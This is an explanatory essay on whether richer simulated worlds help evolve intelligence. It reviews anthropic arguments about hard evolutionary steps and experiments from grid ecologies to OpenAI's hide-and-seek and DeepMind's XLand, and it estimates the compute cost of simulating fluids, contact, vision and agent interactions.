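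Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some suitable kind. Our existence is then no evidence about which universe we are in, because all such observers evolved in either case. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers like us. If the two universes seemed equally likely beforehand, the one where intelligence evolves easily becomes 10^1000 times as likely as the other. That would rescue the evolutionary argument with almost no evidence from biology, which is a good reason to be suspicious of this reasoning. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that there are.

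Under the self-sampling assumption, abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are evidence of how easily they evolve, because we could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it seemed equally likely that echolocation evolves on every comparable planet or on only one in a hundred. Finding it on Earth then makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second. Clever octopuses and crows are similar evidence against the idea that evolving flexible tool use from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck.

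This inference has limits. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once, so their origin could have been very improbable. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Crow or octopus brains may also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level reasoning. Finally, all these animals evolved on Earth, and we have no record of a planet with simpler surroundings, so convergence can't show how much of Earth's richness intelligence needed.

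No other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence. The last steps may be very hard, but our ancestors may also have prevented other species from taking them, by becoming the dominant tool-users and driving competitors extinct. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at when humans appeared. They call a step hard if it would be expected to take longer than Earth stays habitable. If intelligence requires n such steps in sequence, the chance of finishing them within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period. Of the planets where intelligence evolves, only about 21% (0.8^7) would reach it this early if it took seven hard steps, and about 1% if it took 20.

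Earth's history thus probably contains only a handful of hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation doesn't limit how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years to pick, those who succeed would on average have opened it in less than 20 minutes. Our ancestors' rapid progress from ape to human is therefore compatible with a single step so improbable that no feasible rerun of evolution would repeat it.

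## What happens when agents evolve or train in richer simulated worlds?

Experimenters can rerun simulated evolution with a single feature of the world changed, whereas evolution on Earth has only one history to study. Larger, more varied and more competitive simulated worlds have often produced behaviour that simpler ones did not. But most of these experiments changed several features at once, and even their most capable agents are far from general intelligence.

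### A beach without rewards

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents, far larger than in earlier work of this kind. The agents live on a grid of land and water and need water, energy and biomass. Biomass, which makes up their bodies, lies on the ground until an agent eats it and returns there when the agent dies, so the total never changes. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass. An agent with enough spare biomass can copy itself, with small random changes to its neural network. The agents have no score or reward signal, so selection depends only on which ones survive and reproduce.

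Each network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It has no memory and can't learn, so behaviour changes only between parent and child. These agents are Darwinian creatures, the lowest level in Dennett's ranking. Every agent senses its own reserves and the contents of its own square. The experimenters could add a compass or vision covering 7 by 7 squares, and allow an attack that kills every agent in the nine squares ahead.

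On a map with a beach, all the agents that started on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Agents then kept wandering ashore and dying there because they couldn't find their way back. Biomass piled up on land, and the sea could feed fewer and fewer agents. In one run without a compass, on a 256 by 256 grid, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. With a compass, some lineages evolved to walk inland, eat what the dead had left and return to the water, a behavior Bejjani and colleagues call mining. The compass makes up for the agents' lack of memory, because an agent that senses its heading and its water reserve can follow a fixed rule such as "go inland when full, go seaward when thirsty".

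They ran each combination of grid size and compass four times, for up to two million steps:

| Grid | Starting agents | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass | Populations that died out, compass | Average fall in land biomass, compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58% |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 45% |
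| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 20% |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% |

With a compass, mining became reliable on the 256 grid and larger ones. Four runs is a small sample, but a follow-up with 192 runs on two of the grid sizes gave consistent results. Mining appeared at about six times the rate on the 512 grid as on the 128 grid, and at about 35 times the rate with a compass as without one (the plausible range for the compass is wide, from 14 to 89). Adding the compass therefore seems to have mattered more than making the area sixteen times larger.

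The last column of the table covers only the runs where mining arose, meaning that the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% from its peak. Miners removed most of this biomass in the smallest worlds but only about a seventh in the largest, probably because agents that have to return to drink can't reach most of a deep beach. Mining arose more reliably in larger worlds, but the miners there don't seem to have been any better at it.

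Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large map helps only because it offers as many chances for something to happen as many small maps combined. They compared four runs on a 512 × 512 grid, 16 on a 256 × 256 grid and 64 on a 128 × 128 grid, so each set had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining arose in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones. It was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out first.

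Population size seems to explain most of this. On a 256 grid, starting with 128 agents or 8,192 made no difference, because every population soon settled near the number the food could support. Adding food without enlarging the map raised that number and made mining more frequent. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gives a similar explanation in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, an article by John (2026) for Harvard's Kempner Institute. Walsman says an early accident is less likely to wipe out a larger population, so useful behaviour has time to take hold.

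Agents faced much the same problem on the small beach and the large one, but the large beach had more agents and kept enough of them alive for some lineage to solve it. This result is too weak to support the objection to the evolution anchor, because the larger world mainly made a useful behaviour easier to find rather than making intelligence more useful. The anchor also already includes neural computation, which would cover the brains of the extra agents.

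The shape of the land also affected whether mining arose. On a 512 grid with a compass, it arose in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking due east or west always leads to water. It arose in three of four runs beside a channel and in two of four around a lake, where no single direction is always right. A creature that remembered which way it had come would not have this difficulty.

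Vision was useful in an ocean world where agents could attack one another. Agents that could see moved less, ate more and had larger populations, averaging about 63,000 against 23,000 for blind agents on the 1024 grid and 1,090 against 850 on the 128 grid. The relative gap was wider on the larger grid because blind agents did worse there. Their density fell from about five per hundred squares on the 128 grid to two on the 1024 grid, while the density of sighted agents stayed at six or seven. This may be because blind agents often survived by clustering in corners, which are a smaller part of a large map.

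On the largest grid, sighted agents attacked about a quarter as often as blind ones and killed about three times as many agents per attack. On the 128 grid, kills per attack hardly differed between the two, perhaps because an attack covers nine squares and tends to hit an agent when they are tightly clustered. No experiment compared the same world with and without attacks. The closest one halved the damage per attack, and agents then attacked less and their populations grew.

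### Harder signals and rougher ground

Ten years earlier, *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (Kvam, Cesario and colleagues, 2015) had used a world with almost nothing in it to test whether harder problems produce larger brains. Each agent received a stream of paired bits and had to decide which of two sources was sending them, one that sent mostly 01 or one that sent mostly 10. At full strength, each bit was correct 90% of the time in the easiest setting and 60% in the hardest.

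That difference changes what an agent needs to remember. In the easiest setting, a source produces its typical pair 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and the opposite pair 1% of the time, so a single 01 or 10 points to the right source in about 99% of cases. In the hardest setting, the figures are 36% and 16%. A single 01 or 10 then points to the right source in only about 69% of cases, so the agent has to accumulate evidence over many pairs.

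Kvam and colleagues evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations under each combination of seven difficulty levels and nine minimum waiting times before an answer. Brains began with 25 to 30 connections. When agents had to wait 40 steps, their brains ended with about 15 to 20 connections in the easiest settings and nearly 35 in the hardest, where the number was still rising. Agents in the harder settings also based their answers on a longer stretch of the input. Brains shrank in the easy settings even though larger brains were not penalized. Kvam and colleagues note that simpler circuits may withstand random mutations better.

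This result is clean, but the experiment varied noise rather than environmental complexity, since every setting had two sources and two right answers. Difficulty alone doesn't always lead to larger networks. Heesom-Green and colleagues found no larger networks in harder, more seasonal worlds, even when size carried no penalty, and *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) found that changing worlds did not reliably select for larger networks when agents were penalized for using energy. One likely reason for the difference is that extra circuitry let Kvam's agents store evidence, while Heesom-Green's networks had no memory at any size.

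In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) made the ground rougher and let bodies evolve instead of brains. Their animals had a head and up to ten limbs, which allowed about 10^18 designs. Each body learned to move by reinforcement learning, starting from a random controller, and evolution kept the designs that performed best after training. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations.

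Gupta and colleagues used three simulated worlds. In the first, animals crossed flat ground. In the second, they crossed hills, steps and rubble, which were rearranged for each attempt. In the third, they also had to push a box to a target over the same kind of terrain. The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each world and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope, patrolling between two points and moving a ball.

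Bodies that evolved in the box-pushing world did better than those that evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies that evolved on rough ground without a box beat the flat-ground ones on five of the six tasks of agility and stability, but not on the two that involved moving an object. When the bodies had only a fifth of the training, those from both richer worlds had a clearer advantage, and they had it on all the tasks. Within ten generations, the time a body needed to reach a given standard also fell by half, although selection was based only on final performance. Stability and energy efficiency seem to account for much of this.

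The test is a good one because the tasks were new and every controller started from scratch, so any advantage had to come from the body. For the same reason, we can learn little about minds from the result. Selection built part of the solution into the limbs, much as it did in the robots that evolved sensors for telling triangles from squares. Part of the advantage also came from specific practice, since only the box-pushing lineages had ever needed to move an object.

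A similar shortcut affects a recent negative result. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) evolved agents in various foraging worlds to find the simplest one in which the use of information from other agents might evolve. A simple network based on the location of the nearest food quickly satisfied the fitness criterion. The authors conclude that social information needs a more complex environment. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that these worlds were too easy, and adding food patches or obstacles might not have removed the shortcut.

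### Opponents who adapt

Shortcuts are harder to rely on when an opponent can learn to block them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers scored the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents earned no points for touching objects.

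At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in, and within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them. The experimenters expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. A quirk in the simulation made this possible by letting agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

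The OpenAI team also simplified the world step by step and counted how many of these six stages still appeared:

| Walls | Players per team | Boxes | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | 6 |
| None | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | 4 |
| None | 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | 2 |
| None | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | 2 |

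When there were walls, using smaller teams and less varied boxes did not change the number of stages, but without walls, team size mattered a great deal. A wall serves as one side of a shelter, so a lone hider needs fewer boxes to complete it. In the open, a lone hider may never manage to enclose itself and discover that shelters work. If so, the walls made the first step easier by giving hiders a partly built shelter, and the arms race between the teams then produced the later stages.

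The agents' skills were narrower than their tricks suggest. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI retrained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with agents that had no earlier training and agents trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including one that required remembering a starting point. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than the agents with no earlier training, even though hiders build shelters in nearly every game. The team suspects that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused.

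The team also acknowledges that the game probably can't produce a seventh stage. As in Bedau's grid, the agents created new problems for one another that nobody had programmed, but they could do so only while there were still new ways to use the boxes and ramps.

### Many games instead of one

DeepMind tried to avoid that limit by generating the games as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which software combines a terrain, goals and other players to make each game. The goals combine simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid while an opponent can't see you". DeepMind trained agents on 700,000 games, then tested them on games they had never seen.

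The final agent scored in 95% of the held-out test tasks, including every one that people could solve, but scoring requires satisfying the goal for only one of the 900 steps in a game. On a set of hand-written tasks, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 steps, which is better evidence of its ability. It could also play some games that were absent from its training, including a version of capture the flag.

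The agents needed more than a variety of games to learn well. During training, a filter discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that point, and as agents improved, the mix shifted towards stronger opponents and more competitive games. Removing the filter reduced performance considerably. When Stooke and colleagues also removed the other aids to early exploration, the agent learned nothing useful, even though the space of games was still enormous. A rerun of evolution could have the same problem if its world contained every necessary challenge but in an order that no lineage could follow.

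In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added hidden rules to XLand. For instance, when a yellow sphere touched a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, got several attempts at the same task and kept its memory between them. Its network didn't change during the test, so any improvement came from what it remembered. AdA tried combinations of objects, found one that worked and then carried it out faster. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. It improved about as quickly as human players on 30 tasks written by hand, although the players complained of display lag, which may have lowered their scores.

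This work includes the cleanest test of the effect of task variety. The team trained networks of the same size on either 200 million or 25 billion tasks, drawn from the same kinds of terrain and rules. Training on the larger pool raised scores on unseen tasks, most of all on those where the agent did worst. The gain was also greater for the larger of two network sizes, probably because the larger network overfitted the smaller pool. At least in this setting, increasing network size therefore helped more when the tasks were more varied.

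A second comparison held the number of tasks constant and varied how complex they were, for example by making the ground flat. Enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were simple, which is close to what the objection predicts. But the team tested each group of agents on its own kind of task, so the comparison doesn't show that agents from the complex tasks were more capable in general.

The agent's design mattered as well. A standard recurrent network, which compresses its past into a running summary, failed to adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back over stored experiences succeeded.

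AdA could recombine familiar kinds of rule very quickly, but it could not find a new use for an object. It failed a task that people could solve, in which the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Situations like this were extremely rare in training.

### Worlds that agents can alter

Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argued in *JaxLife* that worlds such as hide-and-seek were not expressive enough, because agents there couldn't build advanced machines or discuss mathematics even if they were intelligent enough to do so. JaxLife therefore gives its evolving agents robots that they can program by sending messages. The agents have memory, can message each other and can make land more fertile, and they must gather energy to survive and reproduce.

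Lu and colleagues showed what was possible in their world by hand-designing robots that patrol, carry passengers and improve large areas of land. They also proved that, given unlimited space, a row of robots could carry out any computation that a computer can. Evolution produced much simpler results. In a world with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents came to travel along diagonal stripes of fertile land, and robots moving along the same stripes helped produce food. Later the stripes broke up and energy use declined.

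Lu and colleagues then varied the number of agents, up to 256, as a stand-in for the amount of computation, and tracked several signs of complexity. Large patterns in the land appeared only with enough agents, but the other measures did not rise steadily with population. Energy use per agent was fairly level in the smaller populations, while with 256 agents it surged and crashed as they exhausted their food. Agents' sensitivity to one another's messages grew over time in smaller populations but stayed near zero with 256. Results also varied widely with the starting conditions. JaxLife therefore shows that a world of modest size can allow unlimited sophistication, but that this isn't enough for evolution to get very far in 65,536 steps.

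*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) tested the value of altering the world more directly. Agents could spend energy to release a chemical that others could detect. In the control runs, they spent the same energy but no chemical appeared, so any difference would have to come from the chemical itself. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the two conditions did not differ, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally simple in both, as measured by how much they could be compressed.

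The control is better than in almost any other experiment of this kind, but the null result applies narrowly. A chemical trace offers far fewer possibilities than a ramp or a stone tool. New signals are also of no use to agents that can't evolve new responses to them, and the experimenters attribute the ceiling to a genome that could only rearrange a fixed set of symbols.

Other recent work uses language models instead of evolved networks. In *TerraLingua* (2026), the agents share a world without set objectives and leave behind texts that other agents can use. Such agents may well produce more interesting societies, but they start with skills learned from human writing, so their behaviour is poor evidence about what the simulated world would have selected for.

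### How much the comparisons can settle

Many projects never vary the simulated world. *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021) proposes reaching general AI by simulating ecosystems, and supports the idea with three small demonstrations. In one, simulated goats that could learn from experience evolved a reflex against eating deadly grass, but a reflex against grass that was merely bad for them had no clear advantage. This agrees with the theory of when instinct beats learning. Because the demonstration didn't vary the goats' world, it can't show whether a richer one would have produced more intelligent goats.

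Among the experiments that do vary the world, something else usually varies with it:

| Factor | Most direct comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Bejjani and colleagues: large and small grids with equal total area | Mining more dependable on large grids | Number of agents living together |
| Terrain | Gupta and colleagues: flat and rough ground | Bodies from rough ground learned most movement tasks better | Difficulty of the task |
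| Opponents | Baker and colleagues at OpenAI: hide-and-seek and novelty-seeking | Competition led to more purposeful use of objects | The reward |
| Variety | *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*: 200 million and 25 billion tasks | Higher scores on unseen tasks | Little |
| Change | Heesom-Green and colleagues: one to four seasons | Smaller networks when size carried a penalty | Difficulty of finding food |
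| Actions | *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*: working and dummy chemical | No difference | Little |

Only the tests of variety and of the chemical come close to isolating one factor, and only variety showed an effect. Even a test that isolated one factor perfectly might mislead, because a factor's effect can depend on the others. In hide-and-seek, a researcher who tested team size only in worlds with walls would have concluded that it didn't matter.

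The results are also hard to combine because each group measured something different. Kvam and colleagues counted connections, Gupta and colleagues scored bodies, Bejjani and colleagues tracked biomass, and Lu and colleagues measured energy use. No one has yet given agents from several of these worlds the same tests of general ability, so we can't tell whether a larger beach or a better opponent raises intelligence more, or whether either raises it much.

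The experiments also haven't produced agents far up the scale of intelligence. The agents on Bejjani's beach can't learn during their lives, though even nematodes can. AdA gets much further, since it experiments and remembers what worked, but it came from reinforcement learning on carefully filtered tasks rather than natural selection in an open world. None of these agents has built up knowledge over generations as people do, or developed a language that could be used to pass it on.

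Walsman told John that the Harvard project isn't meant as a new way to engineer AI in the near term. His team is working on spreading its worlds over many processors, hoping to see behaviour more like an octopus's or a bird's. He doesn't know whether that will take an enormous world or could happen in "a relatively small but well-designed environment".

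## Why does a richer world cost more to simulate?

A large simulated world doesn't have to take much computation. The biggest beach that Bejjani and colleagues simulated has more than a million squares but runs on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many similar calculations at once. The realistic waterfall beside the meadow, though far smaller, could occupy a whole supercomputer. The amount of computation depends on how many things the computer has to update, how often, and how many operations each update takes.

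### Adding up the operations

Simulators of physical surroundings usually divide space into cells and time into steps. At each step, the computer calculates the new state of every cell from its old state and its neighbours'. It also moves the creatures' bodies, works out what each creature senses, and resolves encounters between creatures. The number of operations per simulated second is roughly

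C = f × [k × V/h³ + N × (b + s) + q × P]

- f is the number of steps per simulated second.
- V/h³ is the number of cells, the world's volume V divided by the volume of a cell of width h. Updating one cell takes k operations.
- N is the number of creatures. At each step, a creature's body takes b operations and its senses take s.
- P is the number of pairs of creatures that affect each other, and each pair takes q operations.

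Simulating the creatures' brains takes additional compute, which the evolution anchor already includes. Real simulators often update some parts less often than others, so each term can have its own f.

The first term is almost zero in the two-berry meadow, because nothing happens in a square until the creature walks into it. The term becomes large when every square can change by itself and affect the squares around it.

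### Finer cells need shorter steps

Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions makes eight times as many of them. The steps have to get shorter as well. A cell usually responds only to its immediate neighbours, so if the wind crosses two cells in one step, the calculation can't follow it and the errors may grow out of control. *Detailed assessment of calculating drag force with quantum computers* (2024) gives the standard rule, the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition, under which nothing may travel further than the neighbouring cell in one step:

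length of a step ≤ h/u

Here u is the highest speed in the simulation. Halving the cell width creates 2³ times as many cells and halves the time step, so the computer does 2³ × 2 = 16 times as much work. Going from 1 m cells to 1 cm cells multiplies the work by 100⁴, or 10⁸.

Measured run times roughly follow this rule. In *Simulating Astrophysical Magnetic Fields with Smoothed Particle Magnetohydrodynamics* (2015), one program took 90, 1,600 and 40,000 processor-hours on grids with 128, 256 and 512 cells on a side. The first doubling multiplied the time by about 18 and the second by 25, somewhat more than the expected 16. Climate modellers need less extra computing for finer detail if they refine the grid horizontally but keep the same number of layers. Halving the spacing then takes 2² × 2 = 8 times as much computing, and *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) found that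 its model followed this scaling down to a spacing of 1.3 km.

The fastest process in a simulation sets the length of its time step, even if no creature would ever notice that process. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SD3* that models fine enough to show individual storm clouds need equations that also produce sound waves, which force much shorter steps. Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026) used simpler equations on a 2.6 km grid in *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, which allowed longer steps. The choice of equations can therefore affect the amount of computation as much as the choice of grid.

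### One simulated hectare

Suppose a simulation covers a hectare of land, 100 m on each side and 10 m from top to bottom, including the air above the ground. We assume that updating a cell takes 100 operations, which is a round guess.

| | 10 cm cells | 1 cm cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10^8 | 10^11 |
| Steps per simulated second | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cell updates per simulated second | 10^10 | 10^14 |
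| FLOP/s for the hectare, in real time | 10^12 | 10^16 |
| FLOP/s per square metre | 10^8 | 10^12 |

Simulating a world with cells a tenth as wide takes 10,000 times as much computation. At either cell size, the simulation allows speeds of up to 10 m/s, enough for a fresh breeze or a running animal. Including sound, which travels at about 340 m/s, would take 34 times as many time steps.

*LBFAST* (Lauricella, Montessori and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on these figures. Its fluid simulator makes up to 2.3 billion cell updates per second on one A100, a GPU from 2020. Eight of these GPUs ran a grid about a third larger than the coarse hectare at 105 steps per second, so a laboratory could simulate that hectare in real time on a small server. The fine hectare would need about 43,000 GPUs, even if they lost no time exchanging data.

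Simulating real wind would take more computation than those numbers imply, because this kind of simulator takes very short time steps. In one of Lauricella and colleagues' tests, the fluid moved at most 4% of a cell's width per step. At that rate, a 10 m/s wind over 10 cm cells would need 2,500 steps per simulated second instead of 100. Their simulated box also contains no soil, plants or animals.

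Even the fine grid is too coarse for much of what a small animal deals with, because a berry would fill about one cell. So simulators usually treat berries, stones and bodies as separate objects, and use the grid only for air, water and soil.

### Turbulence, contact and sight

Turbulent air forms eddies that break up into smaller eddies, until the air's viscosity smooths them out. Simulating this directly requires cells about as small as the smallest eddies. According to standard theory, the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest grows as the ¾ power of the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by viscosity. For a 10 m/s wind with eddies up to 10 m across, the Reynolds number is about 7 million and the smallest eddies are about 0.1 mm wide. With cells that small, the hectare would need 10^17 of them. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes a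 turbulence simulation that used 4,096 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer for a grid of only 3.5 × 10^13 points.

Doubling the wind speed would make each simulated second take about 16 times as much computation, because the eddies get smaller and move faster. Splashing water adds more fine detail to simulate. *Scalings and simulation requirements in two-phase flows* (2025) finds that flows with a liquid surface need more steps as they become more turbulent or as surface tension gets weaker relative to the flow. Engineers usually avoid most of this computation by replacing the smallest eddies with an estimate of their average effect.

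Contact between solid bodies is hard to simulate for a different reason. When cubes rest in a stack, the force at each point of contact depends on the forces at the others, so the computer has to solve for all of them together, usually by making repeated corrections. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on an RTX 5070, a consumer graphics card, with each running as many copies of a scene as it could. One test moved a robot arm at random, and another dropped a stack of 27 cubes on the ground. Across all copies, Genesis ran 11 million steps per second with the arm and 22,000 with the cubes, a 500-fold difference. With Isaac Lab, the difference was only fourfold (1.9 million against 470,000).

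The stack has more moving parts than the arm, so contact doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap between the two simulators shows how much the software matters too. Some simulators reserve a fixed amount of memory for possible contacts, whether or not they happen. Faster simulators can also be less accurate. Madrona was the fastest with the falling cubes, but when Zhang and colleagues compared a collision with a real experiment, its cubes hardly slowed down and ended up about two metres from where the real ones stopped. In *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), simple landing tasks ran at over 100,000 steps per second, while most tasks with complicated contacts reached about 15,000.

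Vision takes a lot of computation because each creature looks from its own position, so the computer has to draw the scene separately for each one. Suppose a creature sees 64 by 64 pixels, 30 times a second, and drawing a pixel takes 100 operations. Its vision then takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, as much as simulating a tenth of a square metre of the coarse hectare. If it sees 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and shadows and reflections raise the work to 1,000 operations per pixel, its vision takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Vision for a thousand such creatures would take 30 times as much computation as the whole coarse hectare.

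Simple worlds avoid this by giving agents a piece of the map instead of a picture. The agents on the Harvard grid see the 49 squares around them, so there is no perspective to calculate. The slowest part of a simulator varies with the task. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, can be limited by physics, rendering, sensing or memory, and runs much more slowly when the robot has to suck up simulated blood.

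### Encounters between creatures

If every creature can affect every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, as it does for bodies under gravity. But most of those pairs are usually too far apart to matter. *TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2025) divides space into a search grid whose cells are as wide as the longest distance at which two agents interact. Each agent then checks only its own cell and the adjacent ones, 27 cells in three dimensions. If a larger population spreads over a larger area, the work per agent stays about the same. Breitwieser and colleagues simulated 501.51 billion simple agents this way on 84,096 processor cores. Checking every pair would have taken about 10^23 checks per step.

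The search grid helps less when creatures crowd together. Doubling the population of an area also doubles the number of neighbours each creature has, so the number of neighbouring pairs quadruples. Longer sight has a similar effect, because on open ground a creature that can see ten times as far has a hundred times as many others in view. In Mugan and MacIver's simulated chase, planning helped most when prey could see a long way. The search grid may therefore save relatively little in worlds that reward planning, although cover blocks part of the view. Lu and colleagues' JaxLife lets each agent observe only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, which limits the computation but prevents an agent from watching a large crowd.

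### What complexity, change and action add

Adding conditions that call for different behaviour takes almost no computation if a programmer can list them, as with the meadow's 16 combinations of habitat and colour. It takes more if the conditions arise from many kinds of matter and object, each with its own rules. Lauricella and colleagues' simulator drops from 2.3 billion cell updates per second to 1.6 billion when it handles two fluids instead of one. A climate model computes much more, including moisture, clouds and sunlight. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of the whole Earth that made about 20 million atmospheric cell updates per second on each chip. That is about a hundredth of the fluid simulator's rate, even though the chip is newer. Part of the gap is time spent exchanging data.

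Variety also slows GPUs, which are fastest when they do the same thing to many items at once. Klocke and colleagues' model included up to 11 types of plant, and its land component consisted of many small calculations that took longer to start than to carry out. Recording the sequence of calculations once and replaying it made this part of the model 8 to 10 times faster, so much of the extra computing time that variety requires may be avoidable. The extra computing time for finer detail is harder to avoid. If survival depends on whether a nut is cracked, the simulator has to represent details as small as the crack, at least in the nuts that creatures handle.

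Change adds work because the computer can calculate a permanent landscape once and store it, but has to keep updating a changing one, even where no creature is looking. Rain that fills a pond behind a hill, for example, may later affect where animals drink. A simple cycle like the meadow's seasons avoids this, because the computer can work out the state of any square from the date. The extra work comes from change that depends on history, because the computer has to calculate yesterday's state before it can calculate today's. JaxLife has a mild version of this, in which the whole terrain shifts slightly at every step and patches that agents have altered drift back towards their natural state.

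Fast change also requires shorter steps. Whether this slows the whole simulation depends on how well the programmers can separate fast processes from slow ones. Klocke and colleagues used steps of 10 seconds for the atmosphere and 60 seconds for the ocean. They ran the ocean on ordinary processors that would otherwise have been mostly idle, so it added almost nothing to the running time. An engineer could similarly update a forest's soil once a day and its animals' legs a hundred times a second, as long as the animals don't disturb the soil much.

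A wider range of actions, such as digging, can increase the memory and computation a simulation needs. If nobody can disturb the ground, the simulator needs only its height at each point, which for a hectare at 10 cm spacing is a million numbers, or about 4 megabytes. It can also calculate in advance where water will flow and which routes are passable. If creatures can dig a metre down, it has to store the material, moisture and looseness of 10 million cells, which takes about 120 megabytes. Every hole can also redirect water, block a route or collapse, so the simulator can no longer rely on the water flow and routes it calculated in advance.

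Ground that no creature has touched still needs no updates. The extra computation depends on how much of the world creatures change and how far the effects spread, so it can stay small for a long time and then grow as they learn to build. The number of actions matters much less than whether those actions have lasting effects.

### How fast current simulators run

Bejjani and colleagues ran their worlds for up to two million steps on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The smallest beach, 64 by 64 squares, took about 40 minutes. The largest, 1024 by 1024, took about ten hours, and an ocean of the same size with vision and attacks enabled took about 14 hours. The largest beach has 256 times as many squares as the smallest but took only about 14 times as long, because a small grid leaves most of the GPU idle.

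Updating the landscape probably accounts for only a small part of the arithmetic in these worlds. The largest ocean held about 63,000 sighted agents, each with a network of about 22,500 parameters. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter, so the networks needed nearly 3 × 10^9 operations per step. If updating a square takes 100 operations, the landscape needed about 10^8 per step, so even these tiny networks needed nearly 30 times as many operations as the landscape.

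Models of the whole planet are at the other extreme. Klocke and colleagues reached 145.7 simulated days per day at a spacing of 1.25 km, using 20,480 GPUs. Liang and colleagues reached 205.7 days per day at 1.5 km, using 24,576 GPUs, and describe this as surpassing the earlier record. But a coarser grid takes less computation. By the rule of eight, Liang and colleagues' model would run at about 119 days per day at 1.25 km, and Klocke and colleagues' model also includes the carbon cycle. The same adjustment would put the 2023 record at only 26 days per day, so these models have become several times faster in a few years.

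Counting steps per second of real time makes very different worlds easier to compare:

| World | Measured by | GPUs | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, 64 × 64 squares | Bejjani and colleagues | 1 | 750 |
| Beach, 1024 × 1024 squares | Bejjani and colleagues | 1 | 55 |
| Robot arm, 131,072 copies (Genesis) | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 85 for each copy |
| Falling cubes, 4,096 copies (Isaac Lab) | Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 115 for each copy |
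| Fluid, 512 × 512 × 512 cells | Lauricella and colleagues | 1 | 17 |
| Fluid, 512 × 512 × 512 cells | Lauricella and colleagues | 512 | 464 |
| Atmosphere at 1.25 km | Klocke and colleagues | 20,480 | 15 |

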